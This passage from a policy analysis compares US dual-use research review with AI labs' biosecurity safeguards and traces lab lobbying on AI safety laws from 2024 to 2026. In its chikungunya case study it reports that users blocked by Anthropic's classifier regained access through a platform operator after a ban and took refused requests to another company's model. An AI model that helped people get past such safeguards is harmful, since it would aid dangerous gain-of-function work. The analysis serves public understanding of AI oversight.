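| What reviewers disclose | What the company chooses to publish | Annual public reports on the federal body's recommendations, without sensitive details |
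| What follows a breach | Users can lose their accounts; the Forum's briefs set no penalty for companies | Loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion and possible legal penalties |

The system in the federal column is still being set up. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their rules, and federally funded research that might fall into the banned category stays suspended until the rules and review bodies exist.

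Dual-use research review and the companies' own biosecurity rules both start with people assessing their own work. A scientist's declaration then goes to people outside the project and, for a risky experiment, outside the institution, but a company doesn't have to share its assessment with anyone outside.

The federal policy also requires institutions to certify their applications "under penalty of law". A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly falls into the banned category must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The Forum's briefs set no such deadline for a company that finds a dangerous ability in a model it has already released.

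Company rules apply to people who use the model for privately funded or foreign research, which the federal policy mostly cannot cover. A company's automated filter can also block a request as it arrives, while the federal body aims to make its recommendation within 90 days.

Dual-use research review would be hard to apply unchanged to a general-purpose model. A funder reviews one experiment with a stated purpose and a named team, while a company has to judge a model that people will use for purposes the company cannot foresee. Companies could still adopt the separation between the people who do the work and the people who approve it.

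### Have the labs taken a position on dual-use review?

NIST gave the companies an opportunity to discuss this in October 2024, when it asked for comments on the risks of chemical and biological AI models. Its request, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, cited the 2024 DURC policy for the definition of dual-use biological research.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) never mentions that policy or a review modeled on it. The Forum instead asked for research, especially on how general-purpose models might make specialized biological models more dangerous. It also wanted government AI safety institutes to help set norms for reporting test results.

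A web search found no comment to NIST or the White House science office in which an individual lab requested or opposed DURC-style review by name, though the public dockets may contain one. The companies' silence on the term is not evidence that they oppose the idea.

The Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaign group, did use the term "dual-use research of concern" (DURC). It called for a ban on training models on the most dangerous DURC, and for limits on using such research to train specialized AI. These measures would have regulated training data without creating a review of the finished model.

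### A grant application on chikungunya

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the application proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain for weeks or months. The research concerned the virus's ability to spread and evade immunity, and would have made the virus more harmful in animals. Anthropic acknowledged that similar work could lead to better vaccines and treatments. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

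If the scientists had sought US federal money under the July 2026 policy, the funder would first have looked at who they were and where they worked. The policy would have barred funding if their institute was in a "country of concern", however safe the science was. Anthropic did not name the country, but said it was in a region where the company does not offer its services.

If the location was acceptable, reviewers would have compared the proposal with the seven outcomes. It matches at least two: making an agent easier to transmit and undermining immunity to it. They would then have had to decide whether the work could seriously harm society, for example by causing a surge in hospital admissions, and weigh that risk against any benefit for vaccines. If they thought the danger serious enough, the policy would have barred the project as written. The scientists could have proposed a safer version,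 and the federal body would have judged whether the changes were enough.

Reviewers would have had plenty of information for this. The application would have named the key staff and their institutions, and those staff would have had to disclose their other funding. The institution's committee would have assessed the risks and drafted the safety plan with the lead scientist. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies could also have shared what they knew.

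But the policy did not yet exist in May. Anthropic described the grant as "state-sponsored", and there is no sign that the scientists wanted US money, so a US funder would probably never have seen the proposal. Anthropic saw it because someone wanted Claude's help writing it.

Anthropic had the text of the request and the name of the institute. It investigated further and found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life-sciences researchers in regions where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed government authorities and other affected labs, but the platform's operator regained access within days. Claude later helped edit other documents from the chikungunya project, and Anthropic inferred from this that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

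In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) noted that requests Claude refused went to another company's model, and that Anthropic did not say which model or whether it answered. Anthropic's filter therefore denied the scientists Claude's help with one document, but the research apparently continued.

Anthropic could not establish what the scientists intended. It called the people in its report "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant harm. Its account also does not show whether anyone at the institute had reviewed the project's safety.

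Dual-use research review can work without establishing a researcher's intent, because it assumes that legitimate research may still be too dangerous. Reviewers ask what an experiment could produce and who might misuse the results. An AI company could ask the same questions, but it usually sees only the part of a project that the user chooses to show.

### Four more cases, and how to read them

In the other four cases, scientists used Claude to plan experiments on bird flu in mammals, draft a grant application on how orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox) evade immunity, study and optimize venom molecules, and redesign toxins. Anthropic's classifiers limited the bird flu researcher to the company's weakest models but allowed most of the work in the other three cases.

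This was intentional for the venom and toxin projects, because Anthropic had built the filters to keep novices from making known weapons. The Forum's core threshold has the same focus. But all five cases involved working scientists, whose research dual-use review was designed to examine.

Anthropic concluded that a filter could not reliably tell a beneficial project from a harmful one when the science was this technical. It now thinks the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-user programs that check who users are and where they work. In 2025 the Forum still listed identity checks as experimental. Such checks would give companies some of the information that research funders already collect.

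Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, cautioned against reading the cases as evidence of weapons programs. He told Gounder that the pathogens were current public health threats in parts of the world, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. The US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. The scientists who tried to reach Claude from blocked regions may have wanted secrecy, or just the best tools available. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons program, Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications, institution and funding, and any other evidence that their country had such a program.

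Anthropic's wider search supports his caution. In 30 days of activity linked to what it called "adversarial state institutions", the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot easily check its judgment of the rest because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the people involved.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the attempts, but stressed that it did so voluntarily. No US policy requires developers to assess frontier models or specialized biological models for national security risks of this kind. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that labs and federal officials consult each other voluntarily, and that calls for a formal government review are growing. Inglesby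 told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks.

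## 2024 to 2026: what the companies asked of lawmakers and what they resisted

California came close to requiring such assessments in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The "critical harms" it aimed to prevent included mass casualties from biological weapons. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent such harms, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down.

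### Four answers to SB 1047

Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill in a July 2024 letter. It objected to letting the state punish a company before any harm had occurred, arguing that the science of AI safety was too young for fixed rules. It preferred to hold companies liable for catastrophes they had failed to prevent. Wiener accepted several of its suggestions, dropping a planned new agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

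OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that Congress should handle the national security risks of AI and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized any of the bill's provisions.

Google also objected that the bill would hold back AI development in the state. Meta, which let anyone download its models, objected that the bill would make developers responsible for what other people did with a model after its release. Meta argued that this would discourage companies from releasing open models.

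Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. That worry was reasonable in biology, where some of the most relevant tools are specialized models.

### Preemption and the European code

In 2025 the main dispute was over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In March, OpenAI proposed that the White House shield companies from state AI rules if they worked voluntarily with federal testers. Google also asked for federal preemption. Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In September, Meta started a political committee to fight state AI laws, while Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a milder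 successor to SB 1047 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes commitments for developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce several severe risks, including biological ones. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, though Google warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

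### The letter on synthetic DNA

The labs agreed more readily on rules for another industry, nucleic acid synthesis. Four chief executives signed the June 2026 open letter on synthesis screening: Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also signed, according to Quartz (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* lists Kwon, who had written OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, among the signatories.

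The signatories asked Congress to require every seller of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen its orders and keep records of its sales. The records could help investigators trace an attack. Many sellers already screened voluntarily, and some, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed the letter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei urge Congress to guard against AI-enabled bioweapons*).

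Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the bill would make DNA sellers screen both orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless products. It would not place these duties on AI developers.

There is a good case for acting when DNA is ordered, because a check at that stage works whichever AI model the buyer used, even a stolen one or one whose safeguards the buyer had removed. If screening is voluntary, an attacker can look for a seller that doesn't check. The White House rule of November 2026 narrows this gap only for buyers with federal life-sciences funding.

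But a screening law would not require AI labs to test a model, tell the government the results or delay a release, so they gave up very little by signing the letter. Improve the News' *AI CEOs Back DNA Rules to Limit AI-Aided Bioweapons Risk* raises the question of whether the letter was a "power grab by AI giants to crush competition". That is hard to believe of this request, because screening puts no burden on rival AI developers. Any large companies it favors would be DNA sellers that already have screening systems.

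### Anthropic's framework

In the same month, Anthropic asked for duties on companies like itself. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency "alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments need the legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases. The full proposal, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), covers biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, and AI that automates research in ways that could worsen the other three.

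It would apply to a developer whose models need more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if the company also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would not cover a small company with a specialized biology model, the same gap Newsom objected to in SB 1047. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggested that lawmakers might later use a threshold based on what a model can do.

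Covered companies would have to test their models for all four risks and publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, they would have to start working regularly with an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the company's most capable models and say in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. Anthropic worried that companies would shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones at random.

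Anthropic was less definite about the power to block a model, offering lawmakers options instead of a single recommendation. Under the main option, a government agency could act if a company had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the company, stop it from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

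The power Anthropic proposed is much stronger than the funding penalty behind dual-use research review in that it would apply to privately funded companies and some of its penalties would increase with their global revenue.

The framework is weaker in its timing than the mandatory pre-release tests Amodei requested in 2023, because a company could release its model without prior approval and the agency would then have to find a reason to intervene.

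Anthropic asked the government to extend enforceable laboratory safety standards to privately funded biology research, strengthen institutional review committees and vet people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. These measures would fill the largest gap in the federal review of dual-use research. Anthropic did not propose that the same committees review AI models.

### OpenAI's change of position

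That June, OpenAI published its own plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), but asked for no binding duties on AI developers. The plan has five parts: giving trusted institutions access to advanced biology models, speeding up work on vaccines and treatments, building early warning systems, improving diagnosis and emergency response, and measuring both the risks and the benefits. One of the models is GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI had introduced in April for life-sciences research. OpenAI asked governments to name the threats that matter most, fund places to test AI-assisted work, and expand manufacturing capacity.

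OpenAI states in a footnote that it does not approve uses that involve planning, conducting or troubleshooting dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined in Executive Order 14292 or any later US framework. OpenAI's rules therefore apply the federal definition even to trusted users who receive no federal money, though OpenAI decides whether they have complied.

By September 9, OpenAI wanted Congress to pass an AI safety law before adjourning. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", including testing, independent assessment and incident reporting.

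OpenAI also changed its approach to the states. In 2024, Kwon had argued that Congress should deal with these risks. Lehane now wanted states to act until Congress did, and hoped their laws would become a model for a national law. He endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and were awaiting Newsom's decision. AB 1864 would require DNA sellers, and makers of machines that produce DNA in the buyer's laboratory, to follow federal screening standards. SB 813 and AB 1405 dealt with independent AI assessors and auditors, and SB 1119 dealt with protecting children who use chatbots.

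Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. That may be true, but opposing all regulation had also become less practical, because by then several states had passed AI safety laws and Congress was working on a federal one. AB 1864, the only one of the four bills specifically about biology, again put the duties on DNA suppliers.

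### When the government restricted a model

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control rules to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a hacking risk rather than a biological one. Anthropic suspended access for all users on June 12. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

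The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that Amodei disputed the decision and considered the official concern vague and the result of a misunderstanding, but still wanted the government to be able to restrict dangerous technologies. LawAI, a legal research group, left open whether the restriction was wise, but objected that officials had improvised with powers not meant for frontier AI and had given the company "no due process". It wanted Congress to legislate as soon as possible.

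### The bills in Congress

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. A House discussion draft from June would have required large labs to hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

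In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, worked with Klobuchar on a separate bill about catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposed "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

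Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that, as of September 10, senators might introduce the bill the following week. By September 29, talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the parties had not agreed on the text and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

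Anthropic may have contributed to the delay. Punchbowl News reported that the senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with the company put it on hold. Newsquawk relayed the report without explaining the disagreements. Punchbowl cited only unnamed sources, and Cruz's account doesn't mention Anthropic.

The election has since changed the outlook for both bills. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). A bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends will have to be reintroduced.

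### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, and the company confirmed that it was genuine. The bill would let the government block a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

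Anthropic said the bill "represents the proposals" in its June framework, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The bill and the framework differ in several important ways.

| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of harm above the 50-person or $1 billion line |
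| Who decides | A government agency, or a court if lawmakers prefer | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., if the Commerce Department asks |
| Who can evaluate models | Evaluators who meet published standards, and possibly need a license | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Congress overrides them only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework | The bill overrides them |

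Anthropic's draft takes the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California law, where they help define which risks a developer must assess and disclose. The draft uses them instead to limit when the government can stop a model, and it also requires the danger to be imminent.

That condition suits a cyberattack better than a biological weapon. A biological attacker would probably need weeks or months in a laboratory, and the government may have no identifiable plot to show a judge when a company releases a model. Dual-use research review applies before a danger is imminent, but Anthropic's draft has no comparable stage requiring officials to approve a risky model before release.

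The draft would also bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. An order like the one in June would apparently have required a judge's approval. This addresses LawAI's complaint about due process but would slow the government down in a real emergency.

### Too hard on rivals, or too easy on the labs?

Critics of AI regulation often accuse the large labs of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to promote laws that hurt startups. Amodei replied that Anthropic supported exemptions for smaller companies, and pointed out that SB 53 put its strictest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

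Lehane gave a similar answer for OpenAI. He wanted the rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". He also argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier labs currently set most of their own rules.

These exemptions address much of the charge. A company with $500 million in AI revenue can afford an evaluator, and one with $50 million would be exempt under Anthropic's framework. The framework would cover a new company that spent $1 billion a year on research before earning any revenue, but a company with that budget is not small.

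Open models are a harder case because Anthropic's framework is based on the danger that remains after safeguards, and anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. A blocking power could therefore fall more heavily on companies that publish their models than on Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their strongest ones on their own servers. This is close to Meta's complaint about SB 1047. This uneven burden doesn't make the rule wrong, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have copied it. Lehane acknowledged the problem and warned against turning frontier safety rules into "open-weights policy by another name".

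AI safety advocates made the opposite charge about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models harder to stop. Under the draft, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

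Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Anthropic had described the same danger in June. The draft lets labs pay their evaluators if the payment does not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. As a safeguard, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

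Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. He thought the draft's weaknesses came from a company trying to protect itself after the government had targeted it. Commercial interest is another possible explanation, and the text alone does not show which mattered more.

On October 20, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had conceded after several days of criticism that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and had promised to revise it. Cimino suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. The promised revision did not cover the requirement that a danger be imminent. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards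 for evaluators or to define a safe model, so if biological risks grew faster than expected, only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules.
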